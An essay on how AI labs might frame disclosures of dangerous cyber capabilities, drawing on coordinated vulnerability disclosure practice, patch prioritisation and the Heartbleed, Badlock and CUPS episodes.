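# How the framing of AI capability disclosures affects their credibility with cyber defenders

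## What a capability disclosure asks of defenders

A capability disclosure is a statement by an AI developer that one of its models can do something dangerous. In the most pressing cases, a lab finds that a model can discover flaws in widely used programs and write working attacks on them, and it has to tell the defenders, the people who would bear the consequences. Defenders include corporate security teams, system administrators, open-source maintainers and the executives who fund the work. In the best-known case, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from general release.

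Defenders had a routine for receiving warnings long before AI labs began issuing them. It deals with one flaw in one product at a time, and most of what defenders expect from a warning comes from it.

### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security, and an exploit is a working method or program that does so. If a researcher finds a vulnerability in a file server that thousands of companies run, the flaw is a zero-day until the server's maker learns of it. Until then, no fix exists because nobody who could write one knows about the flaw.

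The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated vulnerability disclosures since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with the National Security Agency and three foreign partners, suggests that vendors reply to a researcher's report within two or three business days. It also suggests that they tell researchers what a report must contain, such as a summary or a proof of concept (code that only demonstrates the flaw). Before anyone spends time on a fix, the vendor's analysts check the report themselves, so they don't have to take the researcher's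 word for it.

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The agreed silence while the vendor writes and tests a patch is called an embargo. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes an informal agreement, without the legal force of a confidentiality contract, that should last between a few days and a few months and that any participant may leave at any time. An embargo is more likely to fail the more people know and the longer they have to wait. CISA's guide adds that a long embargo may not reduce the risk, since attackers can find the same flaw on their own.

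On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch with an advisory, and the flaw receives a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, such as CVE-2022-21894. Often the vendor assigns the number itself. The public CVE record describes the flaw, its root cause and its severity, so that customers can check whether they run the affected software.

A patch doesn't make customers safer until they install it. According to *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025), that means finding the affected machines, testing the patch on a copy of the system, installing it and then verifying that the installation worked. Attackers also read advisories, and Nurse cites an industry analysis in which a quarter of high-risk CVEs were attacked on the day they were published.

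### Why security teams rank

No large organisation installs every patch promptly. Nurse's review of the reasons starts with shortages of money and staff, then turns to companies that have no full list of the machines they own. Patches also sometimes break things. In 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at hospitals, airlines and banks, at an estimated cost of $5.4 billion in the United States alone, so administrators have reason to test updates before installing them. Some equipment is especially slow to patch. Guidance from NHS Digital, which ran IT for England's health service, allows three months for patching a medical device.

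Defenders also face a growing number of vulnerabilities. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset that the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date, lists 47,801 CVEs for 2025 and 106,057 for the first eleven months of 2026. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Microsoft's monthly release, which used to carry about 100 advisories, shows the effect on a single team. The September 2026 release carried 975, of which attackers had exploited three, according to a count by Cisco's threat-intelligence unit Talos that appears in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

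That ratio is typical. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025, about 1%, according to CyberScoop, and Cornelißen gives a steady share of roughly 1.4% for 2026. A team that patched vulnerabilities in the order they arrived would spend nearly all its effort on flaws that attackers never exploit, and might still patch an exploited one too late. So teams rank vulnerabilities by priority, and three public signals help them do it.

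The oldest is a severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 on factors such as how complex the attack is and what privileges the attacker needs beforehand. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. A score is usually available early, which is its main advantage, but it measures how bad an attack would be, not whether anyone will attempt one. The ratings are also too coarse to prioritize the current number of flaws. By Epoch AI's figures, 7,995 of the 17,223 CVEs published in November 2026 were high or critical, more than 260 a day. Independent scores have also become scarcer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public database of CVEs, used to score every entry itself. It stopped in April, after submissions had risen 263% in five years, and now adds detail only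 to the entries it considers most important (NIST, 2026).

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) tries to predict statistically whether attackers will exploit a given flaw, which severity ratings leave out. Its developers have tested its forecasts against the activity observed over the following 30 days, but a forecast can still be wrong about an individual flaw.

CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which dates from 2021, only after attackers have used it, so the catalogue contains no forecasts. As runZero's *KEVology* explains, code that proves an attack is possible does not qualify. The list is short, with 324 additions in the year to 27 November according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Defenders can trust it, but somebody has already suffered the attack by the time an entry appears.

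Organisations combine these signals. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, US federal agencies rank flaws by whether the affected system faces the internet, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them. According to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, the tightest deadline is three days, and lower-risk flaws can wait.

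How well any such rule works depends partly on the attackers. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which defenders with a limited patching budget commit to a rule, and an attacker who sees the rule decides which exploits are worth developing. When exploits were cheap to develop, defenders lost less by ranking flaws on an accurate score available at publication. When exploits were expensive, they lost less by first fixing flaws that attackers were known to have used. The costs in the game are invented, so a real team can't use it to determine which case applies to them. But the results give teams a reason to care about a claim that AI has made exploits cheap, even if their current ranking has worked well.

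### A capability has no patch

When the same team receives a capability disclosure, it has nothing to look up in its inventory, because the disclosure names a model rather than a product and has no CVE number or list of affected versions. Often there is no patch, or there are patches for only a handful of the flaws the model found and no details on the rest, which are still under embargo. The ranking signals don't help either. CVSS and EPSS apply to individual flaws, and KEV requires an observed attack, which a lab that has restricted access to its model hopes will never happen.

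Acting on a capability disclosure means making general changes, such as patching faster, putting fewer systems on the internet, hiring people, and shortening the testing that guards against another faulty update like CrowdStrike's. The disclosure concerns the whole backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities and how quickly attackers will exploit it. For an administrator, this is a much larger request than "install this update by Friday", and much easier to put off because it doesn't identify a particular machine to fix.

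Coordinated disclosure normally releases a patch along with news of a vulnerability because, as CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns, that knowledge can help adversaries if the people running the systems have no way to remedy the flaw. A capability disclosure cannot fully follow this practice. The lab can restrict its own model, but it cannot fix everyone's servers, and another developer may build a model that does the same, so there is no date after which everyone can speak freely without risk. The warning applies less strongly to general statements, since telling the world that a model can find holes in web browsers helps an attacker far less than revealing where one hole is. But general statements still carry some risk. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* notes that a skilled person can rediscover a flaw just from knowing which feature of a product contains it. A lab that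 adds detail to make its claim more convincing therefore also increases the risk of helping attackers.

### Belief, action and what makes a claim credible

It would be natural to suppose that a disclosure works if defenders believe it. Belief and action come apart, though, in both directions.

The 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, which affected 147 million people, is a case of defenders believing a warning but not acting on it. Nurse's account of the breach doesn't mention any doubt about the vulnerability. A patch was available, but the company had no working process for installing it. Its chief information officer later described patching as a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down". A more convincing warning would have run into the same problem.

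Defenders may act on a branded vulnerability, one its finders launch with a name and often a logo, without believing it is serious. Heartbleed, from 2014, is a famous example of a branded vulnerability. CERT/CC says a brand doesn't make a flaw technically more dangerous, but the attention can still force vendors to move staff onto it. An engineer may spend a week on a flaw they consider minor because customers have read about it in the news. Rules have a similar effect with less publicity. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, made new vulnerability-handling rules mandatory by 7 December 2026, and providers have to comply whatever they think of the threat.

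Framing is how a finding is presented, including its name, tone, sender, format, order and timing. A lab could put the same test result in a headline, in a table with the test conditions, or in a bulletin from a government agency. These choices may well affect belief and action differently. A dramatic name might persuade a chief executive to approve a budget while convincing the head of engineering that the disclosure is marketing.

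Credibility is how far an audience believes a claim, given who makes it, what evidence comes with it and what the speaker gains. In vulnerability work, the speaker's record counts for a lot because the same people deal with each other repeatedly. CERT/CC calls coordinated disclosure an iterated game, in which someone who breaks an embargo may find others less willing to cooperate next time. AI labs have a shorter record with defenders, and their incentives conflict. Warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise it, because the same capabilities make it an impressive product. But admitting danger also invites regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits, and may frighten off customers.

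A lab's motives would matter less if others could check its evidence. A vendor can run a proof of concept to confirm that a vulnerability is real, but hardly any defender can test a model that the lab has withheld.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses the same amount by making it whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that would lose the speaker too much to be worthwhile if the claim were false. Suppose a defender thinks a lab's alarming claim is 50% likely to be true. If the lab would certainly announce it when true, and would also announce it 80% of the time when false, hearing the announcement should raise the defender's estimate only to about 56%. If the lab stood to lose so much from a false alarm that it would risk one only 10% of the time, the same announcement should raise the estimate to about 91%. For the signal to separate true claims from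 false ones completely, the lab must gain more from being believed than it loses by sending the signal when the claim is true, and gain less than it loses when the claim is false.

It is unclear which acts by a lab meet that condition. Holding back a model looks expensive because the lab gives up sales, but it costs less if the lab lacked the computing power to serve the model widely, or if the secrecy brings publicity worth more than the lost revenue. It is also hard to hold a lab responsible for a mistaken warning. If the predicted attacks never come, the lab can say that its warning prevented them, and it may be right.

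The three main positions on how a lab should disclose a capability differ over what defenders lack. Some people favor a prominent announcement, arguing that the executives who control budgets and approve downtime respond only to news big enough to reach them. Others favor a plain technical report that presents the evidence, because they think practitioners trust what they can examine and discount anything that looks like promotion. A third group argues that a lab's account of its own product will never carry much weight, however careful it is, so an outsider with no stake in the model should test and confirm the claim.

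## The case for publicity: Heartbleed

Heartbleed is the best precedent for publicizing a danger. In April 2014 Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, gave a flaw in encryption software a name, a logo and a website. Within a day, the owners of the world's 100 most popular websites had fixed all but five of them. The case for publicity depends on how much the name sped up those fixes.

The flaw was in OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL has a feature called heartbeat, in which one computer sends another a short message and gets the same message back, to confirm the connection still works. Each message includes its own length, but versions of OpenSSL released from March 2012 didn't check that the length was correct. If a server received a tiny message labeled as a long one, it filled the rest of its reply with other contents of its memory, up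 to 64 kilobytes at a time. According to Codenomicon's page *The Heartbleed Bug*, the company's staff tried this on their own servers and obtained passwords, emails and the private keys that a site uses to prove its identity. The attack left nothing in the logs, so after two years nobody could tell which sites had lost data or what they had lost.

### Convincing the manager

Patrick McKenzie, a software developer, made the case for the brand within days, in an essay on his website, Kalzumeus. He compared Heartbleed with CVE-2013-0156, a flaw found the year before in Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites. McKenzie thought that flaw had come close to wrecking large parts of the internet. Engineers knew about it, but their managers didn't, because neither the number nor the phrase "Rails YAML deserialization vulnerability" meant anything to them. For weeks, frustrated engineers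 told him about vice-presidents who had blocked the repair work because they didn't understand how critical it was.

The attention McKenzie considers scarce is mostly that of the engineer's boss. He imagines a company that has spent $100,000 advertising a product launch, and an engineer who wants to cancel it to fix a server. The engineer is more likely to persuade the boss with a picture of a bleeding heart than with a CVE number. The engineer could also send the boss to heartbleed.com, where the first few paragraphs explained in ordinary words that strangers could read a company's business documents without leaving a trace, whereas the best reference for the Rails flaw was an archived plain-text email. The name Heartbleed also made it clear which flaw engineers were discussing, while people discussing Rails had to work out which "Rails bug" they meant.

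McKenzie defended emotional language about Heartbleed because the flaw really was that serious, but he would object to such language if it distorted the facts. His argument therefore does not support dramatising a modest flaw. He also wrote before anyone had measured how quickly administrators were patching, so his claim that marketing had moved hundreds of thousands of people to act was an impression.

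David Chartier, Codenomicon's chief executive, told the Guardian (2014) that Heartbleed's name, logo and website had helped fuel interest, and that owners were fixing the flaw faster as a result. Chartier had an obvious reason to think so, but Neel Mehta, the Google researcher who had found the same flaw earlier, also gave Codenomicon credit, though he had less reason to. "A logo and a great name goes a long way," he told the Sydney Morning Herald, as quoted in ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files*, adding that he'd had neither.

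### Two discoveries and a failed embargo

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014), the main study of the episode, dates Mehta's discovery of the flaw to 21 March 2014. Google fixed its own servers and told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. CloudFlare and Akamai, two companies that carry traffic for many other websites, were told privately and patched by 4 April. Codenomicon's engineers came across the flaw on 3 April (2 April in the study's timeline) while improving a testing tool, and reported it the same day to NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre.

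Ilkka Sovanto (2014), who worked on the case at the centre, described the next few days in a slide deck titled *Heartbleed*. Staff reproduced the leak that evening and had extracted a private key by 2:45 in the morning. They planned an ordinary coordinated disclosure, in which they would write an explanation, list the affected vendors, contact OpenSSL, and then warn the makers of Linux distributions and the operators of critical infrastructure a few days before an agreed date. As part of this preparation, Codenomicon suggested a plain-language description and a better name than a CVE number, because it thought the public and the press would need both for a flaw this serious. *How and why the 'Heartbleed' bug got its name* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports that a developer, Ossi Herrala, thought of the name on Saturday 5 April. A record that Solar Designer (2014) posted to a security mailing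 list confirms that Codenomicon registered heartbleed.com the same day, two days before the disclosure.

The plan lasted until Monday, 7 April. At 18:19 that day the Finnish centre sent OpenSSL a detailed report. OpenSSL's developers already suspected a leak, and after a second, independent report they judged waiting too risky. They published the fix about two and a half hours later without telling the Finnish centre, which learned of it when a Codenomicon employee phoned. Codenomicon then put its prepared questions and answers on heartbleed.com.

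Many suppliers were no better informed. Red Hat, Debian and a few other operating system makers had less than a day's notice, and Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none. Huzaifa Sidhpurwala (2014) of Red Hat offered details to the other Linux distributions on request and answered most of them. Some wrote when it was night for him, and the flaw was public by the time he read their emails. Administrators who relied on these suppliers therefore heard about Heartbleed before they had a fixed package to install.

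John Edgar of the hosting company DigitalOcean told eWeek that the handling was "absolutely atrocious" and that Codenomicon had used Heartbleed as "a marketing and PR play in the name of security". Codenomicon's chief marketing officer, Hope Frank, replied that the company had only meant to inform people. Edgar conflated the brand with the uneven warning, which had different causes. Jussi Eronen (2014) of the Finnish centre stated that Codenomicon had told only the centre, and that the centre had told only OpenSSL. If so, CloudFlare and Akamai heard early from someone else. Google did not brand its find, but security experts still accused it of playing favourites and keeping the flaw from rivals such as Yahoo, the Illawarra Mercury reported. Two private disclosures had overlapped, which would have caused the same scramble even if Heartbleed had had no name.

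### What administrators fixed and what they skipped

To follow the repairs, Durumeric and colleagues repeatedly scanned the million most popular websites and random 1% samples of all public internet addresses, using a harmless probe that read no private memory. Their scans started two days after the disclosure, so they could only estimate that 24–55% of the popular sites that offered encryption had been vulnerable at the start. For the upper figure, they assumed that every site with heartbeat on a suspect type of server was vulnerable. For the lower one, they counted only sites with encryption features that had arrived in the same OpenSSL release as the flaw.

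At least 44 of the top 100 sites were vulnerable at first. Another researcher's scan found five 22 hours after the disclosure, and after 48 hours there were none. Less popular sites were fixed more slowly. After two days, 11% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable, and the share kept falling for about two weeks before it levelled off. On 4 June, almost two months after the disclosure, it was 3%. Owners had by then fixed roughly 87–94% of the vulnerable popular sites, based on the estimated range at the start. The researchers estimated that the scanner missed up to about a tenth of vulnerable machines, so the true remainder was probably a little larger.

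Patching looks less impressive when all machines are counted. According to Nextgov's *Two Months Later, Heartbleed is Still a Major Issue* (2014), Robert Graham of Errata Security found about 600,000 vulnerable systems at first, around 300,000 after one month and 309,197 after two, so the number barely changed in the second month.

Attackers got the news at the same time as administrators. The Finnish centre saw the first probes on decoy servers about two hours after publication. On the networks that Durumeric and colleagues monitored, the first attempt came after 21 and a half hours, and over the following weeks 692 sources made 5,948 attempts. About two-thirds of the attempts came from two public services that let anybody test a website, so the total overstates the hostile traffic. Traffic recorded before the disclosure showed no sign of an attack, but the recordings covered only some periods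 and four networks.

Patching also did not protect a site whose private key had already been stolen. That site needed a new key, a new certificate (the file that confirms the key belongs to the site) and a formal revocation of the old certificate. Among the popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, 73% patched within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced them, only 19% also revoked the old certificate, and 14% reused the same private key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

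Those figures describe the slower sites, but the prompt ones did not do much better. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) covered sites that had patched early as well as late. Three weeks after the disclosure, owners had replaced only 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked only 13%. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, which suggests that many administrators treated revocation as routine weekday work.

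*The Heartbleed Bug* explained the need for new keys and certificates, but only in the long list of questions and answers. The opening that McKenzie admired gives one instruction, to install the fixed software.

### Writing to the owners

Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues ran an experiment on the machines that were still vulnerable. A scan on 24 April had found 588,686 of them. The researchers excluded printers, security cameras and other embedded devices, 56% of the total, because their owners often had no patch to install. They also excluded addresses belonging to Amazon and to RIPE, Europe's internet address registry, since neither ran the machines directly. They found 4,648 abuse-reporting contacts for the remaining networks and split these at random into two groups. Group A received an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines, information about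 the flaw and a link to a recovery guide. Group B received the same email on 7 May and served as the comparison until then.

After one day, 20.6% of group A had begun to patch, compared with 10.8% of group B. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, a difference of about 13 percentage points, or 47% in relative terms. A contact counted as having begun if it had fixed at least one machine on its list, so the gain in machines repaired could be larger or smaller. Group B caught up after its own email, and both groups levelled off at about 57%. Because everyone had received an email by then, the experiment can't show whether the emails led to repairs that wouldn't otherwise have happened or only made them happen sooner.

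Seventeen of the operators who replied positively filled in a short survey. All had known about Heartbleed before the email and had already done some work on it. They mostly said that they didn't control the remaining vulnerable machines or that their own scans had missed them. The sample is small and skewed toward cooperative operators, but their answers fit the plateau. By late April, these operators already knew about the flaw, and the email helped by identifying the machines they still had to fix. The researchers wondered whether as many operators would have responded if the flaw had not been famous, but their experiment had no obscure flaw for comparison. Later notification experiments with other flaws and wordings bear on that question.

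### How much the name did

The name spread fast. Sean Michael Kerner of eWeek recalled in *Heartbleed a Year Later* that he first called the bug the "Heartbeat SSL flaw", and that by the middle of the next day his editors were asking whether he had made a mistake, because other publications were calling it Heartbleed. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,501 American adults between 23 and 27 April and found that 60% had heard of the bug (*Heartbleed's Impact*, 2014). Of all internet users, 39% had changed a password, closed an account or taken a similar step.

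That is a lot of people to have heard of a programming error, but the story was smaller than it may have seemed to people in the industry. Only 19% of adults had heard "a lot" about Heartbleed, compared with 46% for the tensions between Russia and Ukraine in the same survey. Awareness was higher among college graduates (77%) and in households earning $75,000 or more (75%). Those groups presumably include most of the managers McKenzie had in mind, so the survey gives his mechanism some indirect support.

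But Heartbleed was well suited to publicity, whatever its name. It exposed passwords and keys on a large share of the web. Anyone could test a website for it from outside, and free testing sites soon appeared. The news site Mashable published a list of services whose users should change their passwords, and half of the top 100 sites that Durumeric and colleagues examined had either made a public statement or answered Mashable's questions. A company whose customers can check such a list has a strong reason to act quickly, whether or not the flaw has a logo. The main repair was also a single free update. And the busiest sites, which produced the most striking numbers, employ security staff who could be expected to read an OpenSSL advisory the day it came out.

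Some of the improvement had little to do with how many people had heard the news. Ten networks, mostly belonging to hosting companies, held over half of the vulnerable machines. Between 22 and 23 April, more than two weeks after the Heartbleed brand appeared, the share of vulnerable servers across the internet fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because a few of these companies patched their systems in bulk.

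Separating the effect of Heartbleed's name from that of the flaw itself would require a similar flaw without a name. The closest match is a 2008 error in the version of OpenSSL supplied with Debian, a Linux distribution. It made cryptographic keys easy to guess, and like Heartbleed it called for both a patch and new certificates. Administrators patched Heartbleed somewhat faster, and the researchers concluded that its disclosure and publicity did seem to have helped, although they couldn't pin down the causes. The comparison is rough because it measures progress from the level reached 8.7 days after each disclosure, which leaves out the first week, when a name should matter most. The Debian repair was also more work, because every affected owner had to replace keys as well as install an update. Despite the publicity, owners replaced certificates more slowly after Heartbleed, when the theft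 of a key was only a possibility, than they had in 2008.

Two other comparisons are weaker still. Cobb (2015), writing for IBM, argued that the name had not raised the patch rate at all. Her evidence was that 59% of banking apps built with Apache Cordova, a toolkit for mobile apps, remained unpatched three months after a flaw without a famous name, while owners had patched just over half of the servers affected by Heartbleed after two months. But phone apps and web servers are updated very differently, and the Heartbleed figure is far higher if one counts popular sites from the day of the disclosure. Cris Thomas of IBM's X-Force Red offered a comparison that favors naming. He told Axios, in *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands*, that his team rarely found Heartbleed any more but still kept finding two old Microsoft flaws, MS08-067 and MS17-010. Although those flaws are known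 by numbers, the Conficker worm spread through the first and the WannaCry ransomware through the second, and both attacks made headlines around the world.

The best evidence on what a name can do probably comes from comparing two tasks within the Heartbleed episode, because the brand and the audience were the same for both. Most server owners installed the update, but most did not replace their certificates. The update was one clear action against a known danger, while replacing certificates took several steps, sometimes cost money, and guarded against a theft that might never have happened. Defenders responding to a capability disclosure face work much more like replacing certificates. Heartbleed gives good reason to think that a loud announcement will reach executives, but much less reason to think that their staff will then carry out a long, unglamorous programme of work.

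The name probably helped most in the organisations McKenzie described, where an engineer already understood the problem and needed a manager's approval. No study of Heartbleed isolated that group, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### What Codenomicon gained

Codenomicon's engineers found the flaw while improving a testing tool that the company sold, and heartbleed.com describes that tool. In G5 Cyber Security's *The Marketing of Heartbleed*, Chartier put the site's visits at nearly 4.3 million and acknowledged that Heartbleed had "helped get our name out". In *Exploiting the Exploit* (2014), VDC Research analyst Steve Hoffenberg wrote that Codenomicon deserved thanks for warning the public and that it had "undoubtedly got a huge boost in its profile".

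A year after the disclosure, Synopsys (2015) agreed to buy Codenomicon, which it described in the subheading of its press release as the company that "Independently Discovered Heartbleed Bug". Synopsys did not disclose the price and called the deal immaterial to its finances. Codenomicon already had customers in telecommunications, finance and government, so nobody outside the two companies can say how much of its value came from the Heartbleed brand.

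Codenomicon's gain did little damage to the warning's credibility, because defenders didn't have to trust the company. They could test for the flaw themselves, and Google had also found it. Defenders can't run their own tests on an AI model that has been withheld.

The commercial success did affect later warnings. Hoffenberg expected other security firms to prepare logos and websites for lesser flaws and to overstate the risks. Within five years, according to Axios, logos, websites and PR agents had become standard. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Axios that teams without a mature process for ranking flaws fix the branded ones first, because they want to be able to answer customers who ask. This is McKenzie's mechanism, and it helps only when the branded flaw deserves priority. A specialist told Hackett (2015) of Fortune that Heartbleed had an "exceptionally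 good patch rate", but that a machine with dozens of other unpatched flaws was hardly safe. By 2016, when the finders of the Badlock flaw gave it a name and a logo weeks before releasing any details, many defenders had become suspicious of such branding.

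## The case for plain technical reports

A year before Badlock, the Linux company Red Hat advised its customers to ignore the branding of security flaws. The argument is that a name and a logo don't indicate how dangerous a flaw is, but executives react to headlines and tell their staff to fix the famous flaw first. The staff then have less time for worse flaws that have only a CVE number. If this is right, anyone who finds a danger should publish sober technical detail and leave the ranking to security teams.

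### What a name reveals about risk

In *Don't judge the risk by the logo*, Mark Cox (2015), who ran Red Hat's product security, reviewed a year of flaws and found that famous names covered very different things. Attackers had exploited Heartbleed and Shellshock, a flaw in the command shell that most Linux systems use. Poodle and Freak, two weaknesses in web encryption, worked only for an attacker sitting between the two ends of a connection, and Cox knew of no attacks using them. Turla was malware, so there was no flaw to patch, and Grinch got media attention but wasn't a vulnerability. Two flaws in Java software had public exploits but no brand name. Cox concluded that the flaws that mattered and the flaws with names overlapped but didn't closely match.

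His list doesn't quite support the claim that a name carries no information. Five of the seven branded items in his main review were real vulnerabilities, and attackers had exploited two of them. By comparison, Cyentia's *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v6* found evidence of exploitation for only about 2.6% of the CVEs published in 2019. Five flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and fame may itself attract attackers. But finders tend to name the flaws they think are important, so for someone who knows nothing else about a flaw, a name is probably weak evidence that it is dangerous.

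Some teams have deliberately used public attention in this way. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) describes CVETrends, a free service that flagged the flaws people discussed most on social media, and warns that misinformation can contaminate such data. X closed its free data feed in 2023, which made the data harder to collect.

The premise is much stronger for readers who already have the technical details. A logo adds nothing for an administrator who knows which versions are affected, what an attacker needs beforehand, and whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

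CERT/CC is less hostile to branded names for flaws than Red Hat is. In its guide, it answers "Maybe" when asked whether they are good or bad for security. Its practical advice is closer to the plain-report position. When a flaw gets more press attention than its severity warrants, CERT/CC advises vendors to give users and journalists a clear and accurate account of the facts. It also advises them not to try to suppress what is already public, because that usually brings more publicity.

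In 2020 CERT/CC tried to keep the useful part of vulnerability names while removing the fear. Its Twitter bot, Vulnonym, gave each new CVE a name made of an adjective and a noun. SecurityWeek's *CERT/CC Seeks to Remove Fear Element From Named Vulnerabilities* explains that the bot used the Cantor depairing function, which maps each whole number to a unique pair of whole numbers. The CVE number therefore determined the two words, and nobody could pick a frightening name. CVE-2020-16006 became Privileged Ukulele, and CVE-2020-15996, a high-risk flaw in Chrome for Android, became Brisk Squirt.

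Leigh Metcalf, the CERT/CC analyst behind the Vulnonym bot, objected to names that imply danger. "Not every named vulnerability is a severe vulnerability," she wrote, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* reported. According to Vumetric's *CERT/CC* (2020), she said neutral names only test whether people remember names better than numbers, and she expected researchers to keep choosing their own. So Vulnonym could not show whether calmer names lead to better patching. It also gave finders little reason to switch, since many choose names for their marketing value.

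### Headlines and staff hours

Nobody in this dispute seems to doubt that executives react to headlines. McKenzie's defence of the Heartbleed brand depends on it. A speaker in Fortra's *The Problem with Named Vulnerabilities* (2026) complains that security teams scramble because their executives saw a flaw on CNN or the BBC. Pen Test Partners' *Why I hate named vulnerabilities* grants that publicity gets boards' attention, but warns that decisions then depend more on the finder's talent for promotion than on the risk.

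The evidence that this takes time from worse flaws is thinner. Pen Test Partners, a security testing company, gives one example from its own work. A client had protected its website against Poodle by switching off SSLv3, the old encryption protocol that the flaw affects, but had left on SSLv2, which is older still, and other vulnerable services. The administrators had fixed only the publicized flaw, but without Poodle they might have left both protocols on.

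Red Hat returned to the subject after its 2020 risk report, in a review by Christopher Robinson, then one of its security architects. The company had identified 2,040 CVEs in its products that year. Of the many branded flaws across the industry, Red Hat thought only two deserved extra explanation for customers. Robinson also argued that the names Spectre and Meltdown, given to a family of processor flaws in 2018, made the flaws easier to discuss but did not get them fixed more effectively, though he offered no comparison to support this. His figures do show that Red Hat can rank flaws without relying on logos. It had patches ready within one business day for 31% of the flaws it rated critical, within a week for 89%, and within a month for all of them. Those figures measure how fast Red Hat wrote patches, though, and customers still had to install them.

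Robinson called celebrity vulnerabilities "a crutch for immature or incomplete vulnerability management programs". He may not have intended it, but this implies that they help those programs. Red Hat also has an interest in the question, because its customers pay for calm, expert advice on which flaws matter, and vendors usually prefer little publicity about flaws in their own products.

### Badlock

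SerNet, a German company that sells support for Samba, announced the Badlock bug in late March 2016, three weeks before the patch. Samba is free software that lets Linux and Unix machines share files with Windows ones. SerNet's website gave the bug a name and a logo but no technical details. It described a "crucial security bug" in Windows and Samba and told administrators to "mark the date" because exploits would probably follow soon after publication (Trend Micro, *Is Badlock Naming and Marketing Doing More Harm Than Good?*). People guessed at the details. *Badlock* (Jericho, 2016) discusses a since-deleted tweet by SerNet's Johannes Loxen that seemed to confirm that the flaw would give a remote attacker administrator access.

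The details came out on 12 April and were much milder. An attacker already inside the network who could intercept its traffic could impersonate a user or knock a file server offline. Microsoft rated its part "Important", one level below critical, and rated six of its other bulletins that day critical, according to Threatpost's *Badlock vulnerability falls flat against its hype*. Neither Microsoft nor SerNet knew of any attacks. SerNet staff had tweeted that any marketing benefit was a bonus, and The Register's *Bug hype haters gonna hate hate hate* (2016) pointed out that the company was promoting a Samba flaw while selling Samba support.

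The security company Morphisec claimed in a post that the campaign had drawn attention away from dozens of severe flaws, but nobody measured this effect. Morphisec's example was a flaw in Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several virtual machines on one computer, which Microsoft patched on the same day as the publicized flaw. A team that installed Microsoft's whole April release would have fixed both, so the main harm was probably the three weeks of speculation beforehand.

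Some of the mockery also went too far. Open Source Security's *What happened with Badlock* (2016) called Badlock a nice flaw whose finder was clearly bright, and said no flaw could have matched the hype. The repair changed 227 files in one version of Samba alone. Red Hat's *How Badlock was discovered and fixed* describes almost ten months of work on eight CVEs and criticises the experts who dismissed them. Most of those experts had scored each CVE separately from its short description. But one of the eight was in a component that most of the code behind the other seven relied on, which made the flaws more serious in combination. Red Hat told a reporter that it viewed the issues as "critical", according to Softpedia's *Badlock faciliated MitM and DDoS attacks*. Brief technical summaries can therefore mislead too, in this case by making a flaw look less serious than it was.

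SerNet defended the campaign as a "heads up", and the warning had some value. eWeek's *Badlock Bug Looms Large as April Deadline Nears* suggested the notice might prove very helpful, because Samba can be hard to deploy properly. But to book a maintenance window, administrators need a date and the name of the affected product, and SerNet could have given them both in a plain email.

### A score of 9.9

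In 2024 the researcher Simone Margaritelli raised a similar alarm with a severity score instead of a logo. He had found a series of flaws in CUPS, the printing system on most Linux machines, and reported them on 5 September. On 23 September he posted on X that an outsider could run code on all Linux systems, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10, but didn't mention printing. *CUPS printing system vulnerabilities* (Solar Designer, 2024) describes weeks of public tweets about the dispute without details, and a plan to publish on 6 October. Then the report leaked, and Margaritelli published everything on 26 September with two hours' notice.

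The attack worked only if the victim's machine was running a particular printer-discovery service that the attacker could reach, and somebody then printed on a fake printer that the attacker had added. Even then, the attacker's code ran under a restricted account. Red Hat's *RHSB-2024-002* (2024) states that the company ships the service switched off. Within an hour of publication, Ullrich (2024), in *Patch for Critical CUPS vulnerability*, told readers not to panic. The technical details let an informed outsider quickly see how far the danger extended.

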